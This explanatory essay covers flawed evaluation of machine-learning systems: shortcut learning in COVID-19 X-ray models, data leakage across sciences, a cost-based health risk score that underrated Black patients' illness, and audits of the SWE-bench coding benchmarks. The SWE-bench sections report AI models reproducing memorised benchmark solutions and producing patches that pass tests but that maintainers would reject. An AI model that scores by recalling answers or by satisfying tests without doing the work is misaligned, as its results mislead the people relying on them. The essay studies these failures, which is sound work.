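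Using images from a single hospital would not have removed the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays as coming from either inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed.

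### Auditing the COVID-19 models

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined whether the COVID-19 models were doing the same thing. Researchers had mostly published instructions for building their models instead of the trained models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. His team therefore built a representative model and trained hundreds of variants of it.

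They used two datasets. The mixed dataset combined the GitHub positives with the NIH negatives, as many published studies had done. The Valencia dataset was meant to be a fairer case. Both its positives and its negatives came from hospitals in one Spanish region, and a shared research team had published them, although the negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period. DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. The preprint gives these AUCs:

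| Training data | Held-out images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues described the first drop, from an AUC of 0.992 to 0.76, as a loss of half the model's predictive performance. They evidently measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing, since 0.76 is about half as far above 0.5 as 0.992 is. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported this as accuracy "reduced by half", which is a different and worse result, since half of an AUC of 0.992 would be no better than chance.

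The drop could have had other causes. The complexity of the networks is an unlikely one, because simpler models, which might be less prone to shortcuts, lost just as much performance. The positives in the two datasets might also have differed medically, since pictures in journal articles tend to show obvious disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

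The researchers then looked for the image features behind the predictions. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a model's output, often highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. The researchers also trained a network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders of the image.

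Neither technique proves that a feature affects a prediction, so DeGrave and colleagues edited some images by hand. When they swapped the left and right markers between a positive image and a negative one, the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits establish that the model used the markers and the patient's position, but because they are effects in single images, they do not measure how much of the model's overall AUC came from each.

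### What a test at another hospital can reveal

All of the near-perfect scores in this audit were measured on properly held-out images, and DeGrave and colleagues made sure that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. But a random split of a merged dataset puts images from each collection on both sides. If arrows are associated with COVID-19 in the training images, they are in the test images too, so a model that relies on arrows still scores well. The score is a good estimate of the model's expected error on the merged dataset, but a poor guide to its error in a hospital, where patients with and without COVID-19 are X-rayed on the same machines.

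External validation tests a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it. The link between the irrelevant feature and the disease is often absent or different at a new hospital, so a model that depends on it loses accuracy. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) compared CT datasets from the United States, China, Iran and Russia. Models identified COVID-19 within the dataset they were trained on, but their AUCs dropped close to 0.5 on a different one.

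A model can also pass external validation while using a shortcut, if the shortcut exists at both hospitals. In most hospitals, when patients are too ill to stand, staff usually take the X-ray from the front instead of from behind. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray, and the patient's sex, about as well in external images as in images from their training source. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which is plausible but goes beyond what they measured.

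Collapsed lungs are a clearer example. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a patient who already has one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested classifiers on two large public collections and found that they performed worse when the images with drains were left out. A model that detects drains could do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Testing the model at a new hospital will not show this problem unless someone separates out the patients without drains.

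External results can also be hard to interpret. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUC of Zech and colleagues' NIH model could have been anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81, and a substantial drop could have gone unnoticed. A score may also drop simply because the new patients are harder to diagnose, as with the second set of ImageNet photographs.

The best protection is to collect both positive and negative images from every hospital in a study, as DeGrave and Janizek recommended to Physics World. Adjusting the training method is a weaker remedy. Some methods prevent a model from using information about where an image came from, but if all the positives come from one place, they also prevent it from using signs of the disease.

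### The review of the 2020 papers

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every study from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest images or predict its course. Their search returned 2,212 studies. They kept 415 after an initial screening and 62 after checking quality, and judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

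The quality check mainly concerned documentation. In the 2020 preprint, Roberts and colleagues excluded 258 papers at this stage and kept 61. Of the 215 deep learning papers that failed the check, 61% did not adequately explain how the researchers had chosen the final model, and 58% did not adequately describe how they had prepared the images. Roberts and colleagues stress that exclusion was not a judgement on the quality of the algorithm, and that some excluded papers had appeared in leading journals.

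Using a standard checklist for prediction models, Roberts and colleagues rated 54 of the remaining 61 papers at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven as unclear in at least one. Forty-seven tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported external validation, but one used a test dataset that already contained both of its training datasets.

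That mistake was easy to make because people kept combining public image datasets and releasing the results under new names. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". In one case, someone merged several datasets without realising that one of them already contained another. A researcher who trains on one Frankenstein dataset and tests on another may be testing on the training images, so the model can score well by memorising them. Anyone could contribute images to many of the public repositories, so users could not be sure that the patients had COVID-19.

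A University of Cambridge news item about the review, *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, reported that none of more than 300 models was suitable for detecting or diagnosing COVID-19. But for about 250 of these, the review had found only that the papers left out too much for anyone to reproduce them. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that no paper had given a hospital good reason to use its model. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, for purposes that remain unclear.

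### Later models

The later paper *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) tested an X-ray model on four clinical datasets with 15,097 patients, and the model's AUCs stayed between 0.79 and 0.82. These scores are much less impressive than 0.99, but they are consistent across datasets, which makes them better evidence that a model will work somewhere new. The gap also suggests how much the earlier scores depended on the datasets used.

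Some datasets contain more shortcuts than others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains a shortcut. The networks could do this on COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not on three datasets that medical professionals curated.

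A model's performance can drop even between two sets of X-rays from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report a model whose AUC was 0.76 on X-rays from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022. The drop need not come from shortcuts, since the patients and the disease may also have changed.

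Papers from 2025 suggest that the problem has continued. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), which presents software for finding flaws in X-ray datasets, says that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding more data does not necessarily help. Researchers also continued to publish scores from test images drawn from the same pool as the training images. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* (2025) pooled X-rays and CT scans of 87,231 patients from 19 countries and reports that its model found more than 98% of cases in cross-validation, a procedure in which each portion of the data takes a turn as the test set. Cross-validation within a pool has the same weakness as a random split, so this score cannot rule out that the model learned to recognise where the images came from, although the model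 may well be good.

### Leakage in other fields

Duplicate images and tell-tale markers are both examples of leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define leakage as any spurious link between inputs and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They distinguish eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
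|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a model on its own training data |
| Preparing training and test data together | Copying rare cases to balance the data before splitting it, so that copies end up on both sides |
| Selecting features on all the data | Keeping the inputs that best predict the outcome, test cases included |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray in the training and test data |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes medicine for it |
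| Temporal leakage | Testing a forecasting model on events from before its training data |
| Dependent samples | Testing on new tissue images from patients who also supplied training images |
| Biased test sample | Leaving borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

The last type stretches the usual meaning of leakage, since no information passes from the test data to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes a model look better than it is. They place Zech and colleagues' finding here, as a case of testing at one hospital and making claims about others.

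Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews and critiques from 17 fields, which had found errors in 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes 16 of the 62 COVID-19 studies that Roberts and colleagues kept, and 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions and other legal questions. The list contains only fields where someone had looked for errors and found them, so it doesn't measure how common leakage is in science as a whole. They also point out that a paper with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion, but without adequate evidence for it.

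To find out how much leakage can matter, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The complex models included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better. All four had appeared in leading journals.

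In three of the papers, the leakage came from imputation, filling in missing values with estimates based on the rest of the data. One team had imputed the training and test data together, and two others had wrongly reused an imputed dataset. If the estimates draw on the whole dataset, a filled-in value can carry information about cases the model is not supposed to have seen. The fourth paper used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models still outperformed logistic regression in only one paper, one of the two that had reused an imputed dataset, and their advantage there shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC.

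Most of the 12 papers also did not indicate how uncertain their comparisons were. One paper without leakage reported that its model outperformed several others with an AUC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the AUC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95, and that the model was not significantly better than any of the others.

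## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The COVID-19 models did badly on X-rays from other sources because they had learned the wrong features. This model predicted its label well for new patients, but the label was a poor measure of what hospitals wanted to know.

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex illnesses. The programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and better coordination between the people treating each patient. They are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, commercial risk-scoring tools are used on about 200 million people in the United States each year.

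*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools without naming it. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its subsidiary Optum.

Ideally, a health system would enrol the patients whom the programme would help most, but that is hard to predict because it depends on how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, but insurance claims record spending to the dollar, so the tool's developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Using this metric means assuming that need is a good guide to benefit and that spending is a good guide to need.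 Obermeyer and colleagues tested the second of these assumptions.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool calculated a yearly score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

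A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The score was close to calibrated when the outcome was spending. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. Among the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

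The score was badly calibrated for illness. At its 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Medical measurements also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone would imply a 30% difference in mortality.

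The score could predict spending accurately but misjudge illness because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis.

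Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of spending for a white patient and $4,000 for a Black patient. A model that predicts spending perfectly will give the same score, $20,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. A Black patient with four conditions will score $16,000. If the programme admits patients who score above $18,000, it will accept the white patient with four conditions and reject the equally ill Black patient, even though the model predicted spending correctly for both. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because last year's claims are already lower for patients who went without care.

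Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure why spending differed, but they cite earlier research on two kinds of cause. Poorer patients can find it harder to use care even when insured, for example because they lack transport or cannot leave work. The relationship between patient and doctor also matters. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

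### How many more Black patients would qualify

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To estimate what the share would be without the gap in illness, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping patients across the cut-off. If a Black patient just below it had more chronic conditions than a white patient just above it, the two changed places. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

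News coverage widely repeated this figure. Ledford (2019), in *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms*, reported it as the share that an unbiased algorithm would produce. But the simulation used patients' recorded conditions, which a real model would have to predict. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sicker white patients. The figure is therefore more reliable as a measure of the disparity at the cut-off than as a prediction of what a replacement model would do.

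The retraining experiment is a better guide to that. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total spending, the second predicted avoidable spending (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

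| Label used in training | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, but that share was still well below 46.5%. The new group accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions and about a quarter less of total spending, but almost the same share of avoidable spending. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost little by selecting on predicted illness, and would have done even better by selecting on predicted avoidable spending.

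### Error in the label and error in predicting it

Let Y be a patient's actual spending in a year, and let N be what the spending would have been if everyone with the same illnesses received the same care. For patients with records x, write f(x) for the model's prediction. The average amount by which the model understates N is

E[N | x] − f(x) = (E[N | x] − E[Y | x]) + (E[Y | x] − f(x))

The second bracket is the error in predicting the label. Developers can detect it with a held-out test set and reduce it with more training data or a better model. The first bracket is the error in choosing the label. It does not contain f, so improving the model cannot change it. A larger test set cannot reveal it either, because each added record contains a value of Y but not of N. Even a developer who knew the model's expected error exactly would know only how well it predicted spending.

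Adding inputs to the model can make the problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits this case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model trained on a biased label selects. If people who live far from the nearest clinic go to the doctor less often, adding that distance to the model will improve its predictions of spending and raise its test score. But it will also lower the risk scores of distant patients who are just as ill as those who live nearby.

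Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give a general account of such errors, drawn from the social sciences. They distinguish a construct, which people care about but cannot observe directly, from its operationalization, the way people choose to measure it. Need is a construct, and next year's spending is an operationalization of it. Like Freiesleben and Zezulka, Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state and test the assumptions that link the two. They say that computer scientists mostly test how well a model predicts new data, which takes the operationalization for granted.

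"Measurement and Fairness" divides construct validity into seven aspects. One is face validity, which is whether the results look plausible. A measure of need based on spending does well on this, since care for sicker people usually costs more. It does worse on content validity, which is whether the measure captures the construct and nothing else, because spending depends on access to care as well as on health. A developer could have noticed this problem before collecting any data.

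Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can be falsely reassuring if the other measures have the same flaw. That was a danger here because when the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used health risk algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

A test of predictive validity exposed the problem. Such a test checks whether a measure predicts related things that its makers did not build into it, in this case patients' diagnoses and laboratory results in the year the score was meant to predict. Jacobs and Wallach also see a warning sign in the low share of Black patients among those selected, about 18%. But that figure alone would probably not have alarmed an auditor, because Black patients made up only 11.9% of the sample, so the tool selected them about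 1.6 times as often as white patients. The disparity became visible only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with similar scores and found that the Black patients were sicker.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. People who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count may understate need among patients with poor access to care. Obermeyer told Ledford that rerunning an algorithm with another variable was easy, and that the hard part was finding the right one.

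### The manufacturer's response and the case for cost

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training procedure but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The replication makes it unlikely that the finding was peculiar to one hospital, and much of the disparity could be fixed by changing the label, without a new kind of model.

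The company was more defensive in public. UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the study had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but Obermeyer and colleagues were criticising the use of cost as the label, not how well the model predicted it. Optum called their conclusion "misleading" in a statement quoted by Ledford, because hospitals were supposed to combine the cost model with other information, especially the doctor's expertise.

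In the study's data, 19.2% of the patients whom doctors enrolled were Black. If the hospital had kept the number enrolled from each band of scores the same but picked the patients at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the disparity, at least at this hospital, although their choices also reflected eligibility rules and other factors that the data did not record.

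Predicting cost makes sense for some purposes. An insurer setting prices or a hospital planning its budget needs to know what patients will cost, including any effects of unequal access. Many hospitals also share the financial risk of patients' care under contracts with insurers, and the care programmes are partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable for this reason. They also note that the programmes save money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to expensive hospital care, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable spending is therefore probably a better target than total spending, even for a hospital interested only in money.

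Vendors often sell one score for several of these purposes. Milliman, an actuarial firm that tested its own risk models for racial bias after the study, says its customers use the models for pricing, measuring outcomes and choosing patients for extra help. Milliman leaves past costs out of the inputs so that excessive treatment caused by poor care does not raise a patient's score. But changing the inputs does not change what a model is trained to predict, and evidence that a score works for pricing does not show that it will find the patients who most need help.

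### What researchers and regulators did next

Some later research gives developers ways to check a label before they build a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) lists label bias first among its sources of bias and includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents AEquity, a method used to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black, was enough to identify the least biased of the three. Such a comparison can identify a better label only if someone has recorded one.

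Regulators reacted quickly to the study. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Much of the reform that followed was about removing race from clinical tools, which could not have fixed the spending model because it never used race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race as an input. One such tool is a formula for kidney function with an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier.

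A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule has a similar gap. The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids health-care organisations to discriminate through such tools, which would cover a biased label. But it requires them to look for risky tools only among those with "input variables or factors that measure race" or another protected trait. On a plain reading, a hospital could meet that requirement without examining a model that predicts spending from insurance claims.

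Another federal rule made it easier to find out what a model predicts. From January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included its intended use, the data it had learned from and how its developers had validated it. A hospital could have used this information to ask why a tool for finding sick patients had been validated against spending. In October 2026, the federal office for health information technology finalised a rule that removes this requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of such tools. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors directly, and provides model contract clauses and a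 checklist for auditing a tool before buying it.

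## SWE-bench: passing the tests and doing the work

Programming ability looks easier to measure than medical need, because a computer can run a program and check the result. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses this to grade how well AI models fix bugs and add features in real software. Since 2024, AI companies have promoted their models with scores on its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a vendor's slides, concludes that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. The director assumes that the model had not already seen the benchmark's tasks, that a patch that passes the tests is good enough to use, and that the model will perform for the team as it did on the benchmark.

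### From a bug report to a graded task

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and improve, often on the website GitHub. A bug report or feature request there is called an issue. Someone with a solution submits it as a pull request, and the maintainers, who are responsible for the project's code, decide whether to merge the solution into it. Pull requests often include tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

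Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 Python projects, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). Two groups of tests then run on the result. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue. The second group, the regression tests, passed before the fix and should still pass after it. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit for a task only if all of them pass.

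The programmers who wrote these tests were checking one particular change and knew how it worked, so some tests depend on details that the issue does not mention. In 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers to filter out those with unclear issues or unfair tests. This produced the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that there were 93 reviewers and mentions its earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks still had errors.

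A project's stored history includes its later changes, so when Epoch AI runs SWE-bench, it deletes everything after the date of the issue to keep models from looking up the human fix. Scores depend on both the model and the software around it. When Epoch AI gave models better tools and higher limits in February 2026, their scores rose significantly.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. It considered these flawed tasks extremely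 difficult or impossible to pass, even for the most capable model or human.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one specific implementation. One such task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to include the data types that programmers had declared. The official fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior.

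Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked for things the task did not ask for. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the issue says that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic misses the solution x = 0. The original pull request had fixed this and two other issues at once, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description and then failed the tests for the other two. (The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had flaws of other kinds.)

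Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, at least 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading score of 80.9% was only 2.7 points below this, so a better model had little room to score higher.

Yet scores kept rising. A table in R&D World (2026), compiled from AI companies' own documents, gives 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that the company released in June 2026. A score of 95% means passing 475 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had judged 82 tasks flawed, so even if Fable 5 solved all 418 others, it must also have passed at least 57 of those 82. Those 57 were evidently not impossible. A model could pass some of them by guessing what the tests required, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about others, but OpenAI had also found a less flattering explanation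 in its audit.

### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added the option around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's public release notes describe the option, but a programmer working on the issue before the fix could not have read them.

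OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, official solution and tests, and had it prompt three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns to test for memorized details. Another model rated how much each answer revealed, and a further one checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the solution. All three tested models could reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions exactly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the issue and the corrected line of code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that the official fix had removed.

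These answers show that the models had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, or how much this raised its score. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved account for 6.2 points, but it may have solved some by inference. OpenAI's conclusion that improvements on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure to it is therefore plausible, but the published evidence does not measure the effect.

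Earlier research had found signs of the same problem in simpler coding tests. Ganhotra cites 2024 work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of short programming problems. Models did much better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of the gap could be because common problems are also easier. One remedy is to keep collecting new, dated problems, as the benchmark LiveCodeBench does, so that researchers can test a model on problems that appeared after its training.

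OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other companies to do the same. It did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders could not calculate a model's score on the sound ones. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail containing the results of task reviews, the unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks.

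### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are longer and more realistic but are built in much the same way, from the change histories of software projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation, five months after it was made.

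This audit covered the whole public set. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. Besides overly strict tests and descriptions that omitted requirements, they found misleading descriptions and "low-coverage" tests, which check so little that an incomplete solution can pass.

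A score of 80.3% is hard to explain with so many broken tasks unless models passed many of them. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of points that came from broken tasks, calculated by assuming that the model passed every sound task.

| Source of the estimate | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum points from broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% | 7.7 |
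| OpenAI's overall estimate | about 30% | about 70% | about 10 |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | 14.4 |

Low-coverage tests explain only some of the broken tasks a model can pass. The agents and researcher put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers 9.4%. Even if a model passed all of these tasks, between 3.6 and 5 points would still have to come from tasks with other flaws. The model might have remembered what the tests required. OpenAI's earlier check found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete solution. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both since acknowledged signs of memorisation in footnotes to their scores. A model might also have worked out an unstated requirement from the project's conventions, or the reviewers may have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could reasonably solve.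 The published figures cannot separate these explanations, so subtracting 10 points would not give a correct score.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A software project needs changes that its maintainers are willing to merge, and passing the tests is a proxy for that. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how well this proxy works for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of the tasks. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

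METR put the patches on GitHub in private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed each patch much as they would any other, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR asked them not to reject patches for lacking new tests, because nobody had told the models to write any. The main analysis counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

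Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. They accepted only 68%, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure. For example, if the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

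These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for disagreement between reviewers, though the adjusted averages suggest a little over 40%.

METR gives the 24-point gap a standard error of 2.7 points, but that excludes uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had a single reviewer, its figure may partly reflect one person's standards. The gap was sizeable in all three projects, though, so its existence is much more certain than its size.

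The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the software and some did not properly resolve the issue, although the tests were supposed to catch both of these failures. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted its patches at about the same rate, because many of the additional patches that passed had poor code quality.

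METR tested whether maintainers' strictness about minor details could explain the gap. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The gap was about the same under this standard.

The gap also affects claims about how long a task AI can handle. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the time horizon was about 50 minutes by the automated tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths.

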